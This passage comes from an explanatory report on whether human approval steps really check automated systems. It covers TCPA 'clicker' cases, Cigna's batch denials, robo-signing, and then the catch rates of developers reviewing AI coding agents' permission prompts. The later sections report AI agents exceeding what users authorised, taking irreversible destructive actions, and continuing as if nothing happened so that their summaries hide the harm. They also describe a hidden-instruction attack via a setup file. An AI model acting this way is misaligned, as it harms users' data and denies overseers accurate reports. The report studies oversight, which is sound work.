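For the four applicants, the agent's departure from the plan does change the classification, because the agent alone decided cases that the employee would have decided. The firm may not notice, because its records describe a process in which a person handles doubtful applications. The AEPD suggests requiring human approval for unusual behaviour, such as using a system outside the scope of the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice the median length. Departing from an approved plan seems to count as unusual behaviour too.

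The share sales were algorithmic from the start, so the lower price affects only whether the firm complied with its duties. The €20 minimum was written in the plan but not enforced by a hard limit, which would have stopped the sales. If the agent reached €19 by changing how it sets prices, the firm may also have made a material change without testing it, since ESMA's examples of material changes include changes to how an algorithm determines price.

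An order that the employee had typed out in full, and that the agent only had to forward, would become algorithmic if the agent lowered the price before sending it.

### Twenty applications and one click

The agent assesses all 20 applications and shows the employee a list with a single "approve all" button. Six applicants are under 18, and the manager's fixed rule excludes them. The employee opens four of the other 14 files, agrees with the agent about each, and clicks the button.

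The number of clicks doesn't determine whether a decision counts as human or automated. The ICO expects a reviewer to apply its criteria to each decision about a person, and the AEPD considers whether the reviewer has enough time for each one. An employee who studied all 14 files for two hours and then approved them with one click could have made 14 human decisions.

In this case, the four decisions on files that the employee opened are probably human, and the ten on unopened files are automated. The six rejections under the age rule are probably human decisions in the UK if the software only compared dates, but that is more doubtful in the EU. These classifications are inferences, because the guidance refers to decisions rather than clicks.

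Even the four reviewed decisions are at risk if the employee can only approve or refuse the whole batch, because correcting one result would mean holding up the other 19. A separate control beside each name would avoid this problem.

The firm also needs to know afterwards which files the employee opened. If it can't tell, the safest course is to treat all 20 decisions as automated. The ICO similarly advises a firm to apply the safeguards to everyone if it can't confidently tell which people face serious effects.

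The laws are easier to apply when the same button is used for the firm's other actions. A single click on a list of ten purchases is probably an individual's action at the time of each purchase, as long as the agent places the orders straight away. For share orders, ESMA mentions traders who authorise "single or multiple orders" before submission, and it treats the trading as algorithmic in both cases. The firm would therefore have the same duties whether the employee approved the 30 orders one at a time or all at once.

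## Have laws that turn on a human act produced empty approvals?

If a person's click changes a firm's legal position, the firm has a reason to pay someone just to click. AI agents are too new to show how firms respond, but older US laws on telephone calls, insurance claims, foreclosures and hiring also depend on what a person does. In each case, people may have approved without looking because of the law, or because they had too much work for the time available. If a company adds a person only where the law rewards it, that is a good sign that the law was the cause. These cases came to light through lawsuits, leaked records and audits, so they provide little evidence of how often reviewers elsewhere did their jobs well.

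### One click for each call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) bans most calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system" unless the person called has agreed. A caller who breaks the rule can owe $500 to $1,500 per call, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Act defines such a system as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them.

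This definition doesn't mention human intervention. The Federal Communications Commission, which implements the Act, introduced the idea in rulings from 2003 onwards, suggesting that equipment might count as automatic if it could dial without human intervention. Many courts made this their main test.

LiveVox, which sells call-centre software, offers a product called Human Call Initiator that suits the test. A debt collector uploads a list of phone numbers, and the software presents them to a "clicker agent", who launches each call by clicking a box. If somebody answers, the call goes to a "closer agent", so the clicker agent never speaks to the customer.

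In the LiveVox user guide *Human Call Initiator (HCI) Clicker Agents*, Parkhill explains that the clicker can also press the Enter key. The screen shows how many closers are free and how many calls are on hold, so the clicker knows how fast to go. According to the guide, the product allows more calls than dialling ten digits by hand and can reduce legal risk under the TCPA.

### The 206 calls to Maurice Collins

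Between January and October 2015, the National Student Loan Program, a non-profit loan guarantor, rang Maurice Collins's mobile phone 206 times about late payments. Collins told its staff at least once to stop. If every call had broken the Act, the organisation would have owed between $103,000 and $309,000.

Collins sued, and both sides agreed that a clicker had launched each call. Collins argued that this human intervention wasn't "meaningful", because clickers worked through the list from bottom to top and had no button to decline or skip a number. In *Collins v. National Student Loan Program*, the federal judge, Bumb (2018), did not dispute this description and acknowledged that the human role "may seem minimal". But the court found that the system was not automatic, because it could not place a call until somebody clicked.

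The ruling agreed with earlier ones. The law firm Sessions counted at least nine decisions by the end of 2018 that found the LiveVox product was not an automatic dialler, and none that found it was.

The clicks were even emptier than most rubber-stamp approvals. An employee who approves an AI agent's purchases without reading them can still refuse one, but on Collins's account, a clicker's only alternative to clicking was to stop working. Even a clicker who knew that Collins had asked for the calls to end could not have removed the number from the queue.

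### Why the organisation paid for clickers

The National Student Loan Program also called landlines, which this part of the Act doesn't cover. It sorted its numbers into mobiles and landlines and loaded them into separate LiveVox systems. The landline system had some features of a predictive dialler, which is software that places calls automatically and tries to time them for when staff are free to talk.

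This comparison is strong evidence that the law caused the clicks. The organisation was collecting the same kind of debt from the same kind of borrower in both cases, so cost and volume can't easily explain why it paid people to launch calls to mobiles but let software dial landlines.

The industry's marketing and legal advice suggest the same thing. The law firm Severson & Werson notes that courts had ruled against companies that used a LiveVox system that dialled automatically. After a debt collector that used clickers won a case in 2016, Morrison Foerster advised companies worried about the TCPA to choose systems in which human intervention is essential. Smart Customer Service's *LiveVox Debuts TCPA Risk Mitigation Suite for Contact Centers* describes four dialling systems, from manual to automated, that let call centres choose their "trade-off between risk and efficiency". insideARM reports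 that LiveVox later added a product for sending text messages by hand.

The clickers may have helped the people they called in one way. A predictive dialler can ring someone when no staff member is free to talk, but in the 2016 case a clicker couldn't launch a call unless a closer was available. However, software could enforce this without a clicker's judgement. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that in *Meier v. Allied Interstate*, a case about the same product, the system showed clickers no numbers when all the closers were busy.

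### From human intervention to number generators

In April 2021, the Supreme Court made the clicker much less important. *Facebook v. Duguid* concerned unwanted text messages that Facebook had sent to a number in its database. Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the Court unanimously held that a device counts as an automatic dialling system only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers. In a footnote, the Court observed that all devices need some human intervention and declined to make judges decide how much automation is too much.

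Debt collectors normally call from lists of people who owe money, so most of their systems fall outside this definition even if no person clicks to place the calls. Troutman (2021), in *Months after TCPA ruling, footnote leaves long, troublesome tail*, wrote that the decision undermined the human intervention standard, the "former bedrock" of TCPA case law.

In *Richard Meier v. Allied Interstate LLC* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied the new definition to LiveVox and held that a system that stores a customer's list in order doesn't use a sequential number generator. It added that Meier would have lost anyway, because the dialler could not work without a person clicking on numbers. The ruling is unpublished and generally doesn't bind later courts, but it shows that judges still accepted a click as enough human involvement after *Duguid*.

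LiveVox still offered its clicker product in August 2025, when it updated its user guide, and still described it as a way to reduce TCPA risk. If the federal Act was the only reason to employ clickers, companies should have started to drop them after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision. Some customers may be cautious, or worried about state laws such as Florida's 2021 statute, which covered automated systems for selecting or dialling numbers. The guide doesn't give the number of companies that still use clickers, so it is hard to know how much the decision changed.

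### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Under the TCPA, courts accepted a click from someone who exercised no judgement. Insurance law in many US states is more demanding. A doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds, and regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, handled such denials. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") list showed which tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for denial. According to former employees, a company doctor then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

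Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to deny 50.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and that no patient is refused care, because the review happens after treatment. Cigna told Hilton (2025) that PxDx is a simple matching process and does not use AI or an algorithm (*California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

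Cost seems to explain why the reviews were so short. Former executives told ProPublica that a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, since a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it. Paying small claims was cheaper. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review would have cost more than that, so the change saved money only if doctors didn't do one.

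A doctor probably signed only because the law required it. The software had already found the mismatch, and according to the former employees, the signature added no medical judgement. Without the requirement, Cigna could have sent the same denials without a doctor's signature.

For over a decade, the stricter legal standard did little to stop the practice, because patients couldn't see whether anyone had opened their files. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did was a doctor. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. He lost his first appeal, but an outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

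### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors controlled the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, holding that the plans could not reasonably be read to allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

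This is almost the opposite of the reasoning in *Collins*. Courts understood the TCPA test to depend only on whether a person had to act before the system could dial. Cigna promised in its plans that a doctor would make a decision, so it wasn't enough for a doctor to approve the software's decision.

Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. He granted part of the motion. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits failed, although they could amend them. Three plaintiffs also lacked standing to sue over PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it hadn't used PxDx to deny their claims.

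The case has not yet gone to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed in August, proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action run from October 2026 to March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. By August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and faced another class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

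### Ten thousand affidavits a month

US mortgage companies had a similar problem with signatures after the 2007 housing crash. In roughly half the states, a lender usually has to sue to foreclose on a home. To win without a trial, the lender files an affidavit in which someone swears to have personal knowledge of the loan records and confirms what the borrower owes. The requirement gives the court a witness who has checked the records.

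When mortgage defaults soared, companies had staff sign affidavits in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. An employee of GMAC Mortgage, one of the largest servicers, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. At that rate, someone who did nothing else all day would have about a minute for each. He didn't check most of their contents, and he signed without the required notary present.

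In September 2010, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and a judge in Maine threw out a foreclosure judgment that relied on one of the employee's affidavits. Other large servicers also paused foreclosures that autumn. In 2012, the five largest servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion, most of it relief for borrowers. The settlement covered other abuses and required servicers to base affidavits on a real review of the records.

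The affidavit requirement made employees sign, but gave companies no reason to prefer signatures without review. A company could lose its case over a false affidavit, and the signer could be punished. The more likely cause of the unreviewed signatures is that foreclosures rose much faster than the number of people trained to check them, at companies that didn't want to pay for more staff. The law also contributed, because courts rarely questioned affidavits that nobody challenged, and many homeowners never appeared in court.

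Most of the unread affidavits may have been right about the basic debt. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files in a review published in 2011 and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they found a small number of foreclosures that shouldn't have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was entitled to protection as a member of the armed forces or was keeping up with a trial loan modification. A careful reader of the file might have caught these errors, which a reviewer who assumed that every case was typical would have missed.

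### Employers who decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only to tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

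The city's rules list three ways to meet that condition, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The employer can rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. If an employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight, an interview 30%, and experience and references 20% each, the law doesn't cover the tool, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. The law would cover it if the score counted for 35% and the interview for 25%.

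The employer makes this judgement itself, and applicants can't see the weights. An employer's policy might also set equal weights while its busy recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found few of the required documents:

| Employers | Number searched | With a published audit | With a notice to candidates |
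|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". The sample also overrepresented professional jobs, since it came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates. In addition, the students couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

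The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, but others seem to have misunderstood the rules. Several companies' websites said they didn't rely "solely" on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

A state audit in December 2025 found that the city was checking compliance poorly. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 had already published bias audits, so the comparison reveals little about the employers most relevant here, those that had decided the law didn't cover them. Complaints weren't making up for the poor checks either, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to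 the city's helpline never reached the right department.

It is hard to tell whether Local Law 144 produced any empty approvals. Recruiters were already involved in hiring before it took effect, and *Null Compliance* found no vendor that appeared to offer a tool to replace them completely. With hundreds of applicants for a job, many recruiters would probably rely on a score under any law. The law added a reason to describe the recruiter's role as larger than it was. It may also have led some employers to give their recruiters a larger role, but the public documents don't show whether the role itself changed or only its description.

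The law did cause some employers to change which tools they used. One told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others avoiding them altogether. They may have wanted to avoid legal risk as well as the price of an audit, since a published audit with a bad result could help someone bring a discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for audits and then not published them.

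Enforcement may become stricter. The city agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations, which could reveal how recruiters actually use a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the responsible agency had more money and staff and was enforcing more aggressively in general. But the city told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to set up a process for finding likely violators before anyone complains.

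Other places are adopting similar tests. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that from October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to disclose a tool if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Employers there will also have to judge how much a score influenced the person making the decision.

### In defence of the slow human step

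One argument for keeping even a fairly empty human step is that having a person act on every item slows the system down, which limits the damage it can do before somebody notices a problem. The step also costs money, which may discourage a company from taking actions that are barely worth it.

Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because a proper review cost more than the claim was worth. Patients therefore benefited from the review requirement even when no doctor looked at their claims. But Cigna also paid for some tests it considered unnecessary, and the former executive who helped create PxDx argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse such claims. The benefit to patients disappeared once Cigna found a way to make the human step cost almost nothing. An "approve all" button on a list of an AI agent's decisions would remove the benefit of review in the same way.

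The effect was weaker for telephone calls. A clicker launches one call at a time, and the software company Convoso, in a press release carried by CMSWire, promotes its product as a way to avoid the extra cost of clicker agents. But Collins still received about three calls every four days. A limit on the number of calls to one person would have protected him better, without requiring a clicker.

Another argument for requiring a human step is that it leaves somebody answerable. It did so to some extent in the foreclosure cases. Because a named employee had sworn to the facts, homeowners' lawyers could question him under oath, and his answers exposed the practice. Cigna's denial letters also carried a doctor's name, and its internal records showed how many claims each doctor had denied. But in the Uber case, the company couldn't show what qualifications its reviewers had.

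The person who signs may not be the right one to hold responsible, though. The GMAC employee didn't decide how many homes the company would foreclose on, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards on how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. If the law punishes only the signer, managers have little reason to allow more time for review.

The clickers did even less for accountability. The *Collins* opinion doesn't name any of them, and they had made no decision that a lawyer could ask them to explain. If software had placed all 206 calls, the organisation Collins sued would have been just as easy to identify, and it might have lost the case.

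## How well do people review a machine's output one item at a time?

Coding agents provide better evidence than lawsuits and audits of how often an ordinary reviewer would stop something harmful, because the software can log each request and answer, and researchers can insert harmful requests among the real ones. Much of the data comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. This per-action review was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans until August 2026.

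### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users approve 93% of permission prompts. When the company announced the change of default, it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts if one in 200 were harmful. Users who reject 3% may be rejecting some safe commands, for example because they want the agent to use a different tool. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

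Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, a far higher rate than for permission prompts. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and raise questions that developers have opinions about. But many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a developer can reject a harmless plan for being slow or clumsy. Approving a plan also gives limited protection, because the agent may then do something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers nonetheless treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

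Developers differ in how carefully they say they review an agent's permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of working faster.

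In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This suggests how a high approval rate could be compatible with good protection, because a developer who approves routine requests with little scrutiny but checks deletions carefully would still catch the worst mistakes. Surveys can't show whether developers really do this, because people tend to overrate their own care.

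### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

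The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the tester and auto mode disagreed, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
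| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the software, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the software alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the software blocked and 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too. A person backing up the software would also have to read nearly every prompt, because the software allows nearly every action.

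The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but so may differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Even a fresh reviewer could miss problems when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare, such as a certain type of abnormal blood cell, answer "no" more often and miss more real cases. Someone approving an agent's commands is in a similar position. After 40 harmless requests, they can reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, and they are usually right.

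### Experiments with higher catch rates

Other studies have found that people do much better. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Some of these were hard to spot, such as a request to send an approved recipient a file that had an ordinary name but contained data the user had said not to share.

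| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

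Even with the most minimal prompt, these reviewers stopped 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. People who reviewed each action did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, blocking 59.6% of overreaching actions in an 18-action session.

The volunteers worked under easier conditions than Anthropic's testers. Their sessions were short, harmful requests were common, and they had nothing to do except review. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work, and the prompts interrupted them, so the 13.6% rate is not a fixed limit on human attention. Still, a developer who uses an agent all day is more like Anthropic's testers in these respects than like a volunteer with 12 requests to judge.

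Better prompts also had drawbacks. Reviewers took at least twice as long with the two fullest versions as with the short description, and they refused slightly more of the harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours to review.

### From paid testers to real projects

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was testing its own product and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. A company in that position can unintentionally choose test commands that are dangerous but that its software is good at recognising.

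Auto mode looked less effective in Anthropic's March report, which found that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. (This 17% is unrelated to the testers' early catch rate.) Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had caught at least a few. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people check major changes to live systems themselves.

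A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since software that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In the March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. That is low enough to make its catch rate meaningful, though the sample came only from Anthropic's staff.

The testers' catch rate was probably lower than it would have been on their own projects, because they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Some developers told Salerno and colleagues that they pay less attention when an agent runs in a controlled environment, and 30.8% of survey respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester in an artificial environment could reasonably have decided that an alarming command didn't matter.

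Other features of the test probably raised the share of testers who stopped the command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful requests look routine. Nobody knows the net effect of all these influences. But even if developers protecting their own work stopped such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 41% of them.

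### Turning the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without their approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow whatever the agent runs through a programming language such as Python. The two permissions are nearly equivalent in practice, because a Python script can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

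Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. So even if a company's written policy requires developers to approve each command, many of them may not be doing so.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every severity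 level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from real work, which makes it more relevant in one way than the test with paid testers, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Users chose their own mode, and those with the most delicate work may have kept manual approval for that reason. Serious accidents would then be more common in their sessions even if manual review helped prevent them. Broad standing rules may also explain part of the gap. Auto mode sets these rules aside, but in manual mode they let commands run without anyone seeing them, so some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed. Because Anthropic examined only flagged sessions, neither percentage is the rate of serious harm in ordinary use.

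### Commands that hide their effects

Some prompts are hard to review even for someone who reads every word. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, covering 13 products, from between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is developers' slang for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet caused damage.

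The researchers traced each report to causes in the AI model, the surrounding software, the user's review, or some combination. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. Some reports involved both problems.

In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The permission prompt showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The user could also choose to skip future prompts for the editing command. A programmer could work out what the chain did, but that would take far more effort than reading "change this word in this file".

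A short command can be just as opaque. The command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, though it looks like routine installation. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the file to copy the user's passwords, the user could read the prompt slowly, understand every word and still approve the theft, because the harmful part isn't on the screen. In the Citigroup case, by contrast, much of the necessary information was on the screen and the trader clicked past it.

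When review fails, the damage is often permanent. Among reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was irreversible, through lost data or leaked secrets. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so a user who relied on its summary might not learn of the harm.

These counts can't show how often approval prompts fail. A user who reads a prompt and refuses a bad command has little reason to post about it, so the sample leaves out most successes. It also overrepresents popular products and dramatic accidents. The study is more useful for showing how review fails. It suggests that the two failures make each other worse, because users who often see prompts they can't interpret have a reason to turn them off.

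People can miss a defect even when they examine the work at length. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements and physical responses as well as their results. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A log showing that a reviewer had a file open for five minutes is therefore better evidence of effort than of a sound review.

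### Recommendations about job and loan applicants

Human review is harder to assess for decisions about people than in coding tests, which involve plainly harmful actions. A single rejection can look reasonable even when the system treats a whole group unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment on this kind of review with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

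In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had taken part in two paid tasks. One task was adding numbers, and the other tested whether they would return money someone had lent them. A "fair" version of the AI ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

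Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third saw the fair version's grades, and a third saw the generic version's. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much an applicant's gender and nationality had raised or lowered the grade.

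The warning had no measurable effect on how much people followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

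Participants often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and found no automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily. The AI's preferences still affected the results, because even a small influence on each choice changes who gets hired over thousands of choices.

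This is a problem for the tests in data protection law. The professionals had authority to decide, could see the reasons behind each grade and often disagreed with it. A firm with similar records would have a strong argument that humans were meaningfully involved in its decisions, but those decisions could still be discriminatory. Frequent disagreement shows that people are making choices, but not that they are correcting the machine's errors. When participants departed from the fair AI's advice, they were sometimes following their own preferences for certain applicants.

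Most participants also had a financial incentive not to correct the AI, because they would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did from their own choices. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough, so organisations should monitor outcomes and show reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

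The experiment differs from the investment firm's review of 20 account applications. Participants chose between two people, whereas the firm's employee accepts or rejects one application at a time. Only a few euros were at stake in the experiment. Participants also knew about the bias in advance, but the firm's employee would usually have no warning of it.

### Expected catches

A simple model combines the number of prompts with the reviewer's attention. The reviewer has some probability of noticing and stopping each harmful action, and adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of catches, meaning the average over many similar sessions. This holds even if the catches are related, for example because a reviewer who misses one command tends to miss a similar one.

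Suppose an agent's session has 200 prompts, and two harmful actions fall at random among them. Assume the reviewer stops 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Each harmful action has a one-in-four chance of falling in the first 50, so the probability of catching it is 0.25 × 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.08. With two harmful actions per session, the reviewer would catch an average of 0.16 per session, or about one every six sessions.

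If the reviewer sees only 20 prompts and both harmful actions are among them, the expected number of harmful actions stopped doubles to 2 × 0.17 = 0.34. On average, though, 1.66 of the two still go ahead.

The catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, but the other numbers are illustrative. Real sessions may contain no harmful actions or many, and an agent under attack may produce them in a cluster. The sudden drop after 50 prompts is a simplification, since attention probably declines gradually. The model also counts every catch equally, although it matters more to stop the deletion of a customer database than of a scratch file.

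The most generous assumption is that both harmful actions remain among the 20 prompts. The table shows the results if that assumption is false, and if the reviewer becomes more attentive.

| What the reviewer sees | Catch rate | Expected catches out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 prompts | 17%, then 5% | 0.16 |
| 20 prompts, including both harmful actions | 17% | 0.34 |
| 20 prompts picked at random from the 200 | 17% | 0.03 |
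| 20 prompts, including both harmful actions | 45% | 0.90 |

If a firm cuts the prompts from 200 to 20 at random, the remaining 20 contain only 0.2 harmful actions on average, and the reviewer catches far fewer than before because the other 180 actions run without review. At a 17% catch rate, the reviewer would catch an average of 0.34 harmful actions if the shorter list kept all of them, compared with 0.16 from the full list. The shorter list therefore catches more only if it keeps more than about 47% of the harmful actions (0.16 / 0.34).

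The last row uses the 45% that Hossain and colleagues found with their plainest prompt, when half of the requests were harmful. Cutting the list from 200 prompts to 20 might bring a reviewer closer to that rate, because harmful actions would make up 10% of the prompts instead of 1%, which would weaken the prevalence effect. But it wouldn't help a reviewer judge "python3 setup.py" if they can't tell what the command will do.

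Shortening the list safely requires a way to pick out most of the dangerous actions, and software that can do this could often block them itself. A person is more useful where the danger depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the software had identified the action as risky but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. If someone asks an agent to "clean up old branches" of a project, the software can detect that deleting the copies on a shared server is irreversible, but only the user knows whether the request included them.

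## Do standing rules and session-wide permissions work better?

Standing rules and session-wide permissions reduce the number of prompts a user has to answer. Whether they also stop more harmful actions depends on how much the advance approval decides, and in an August 2026 experiment it decided very little.

### What products let people approve

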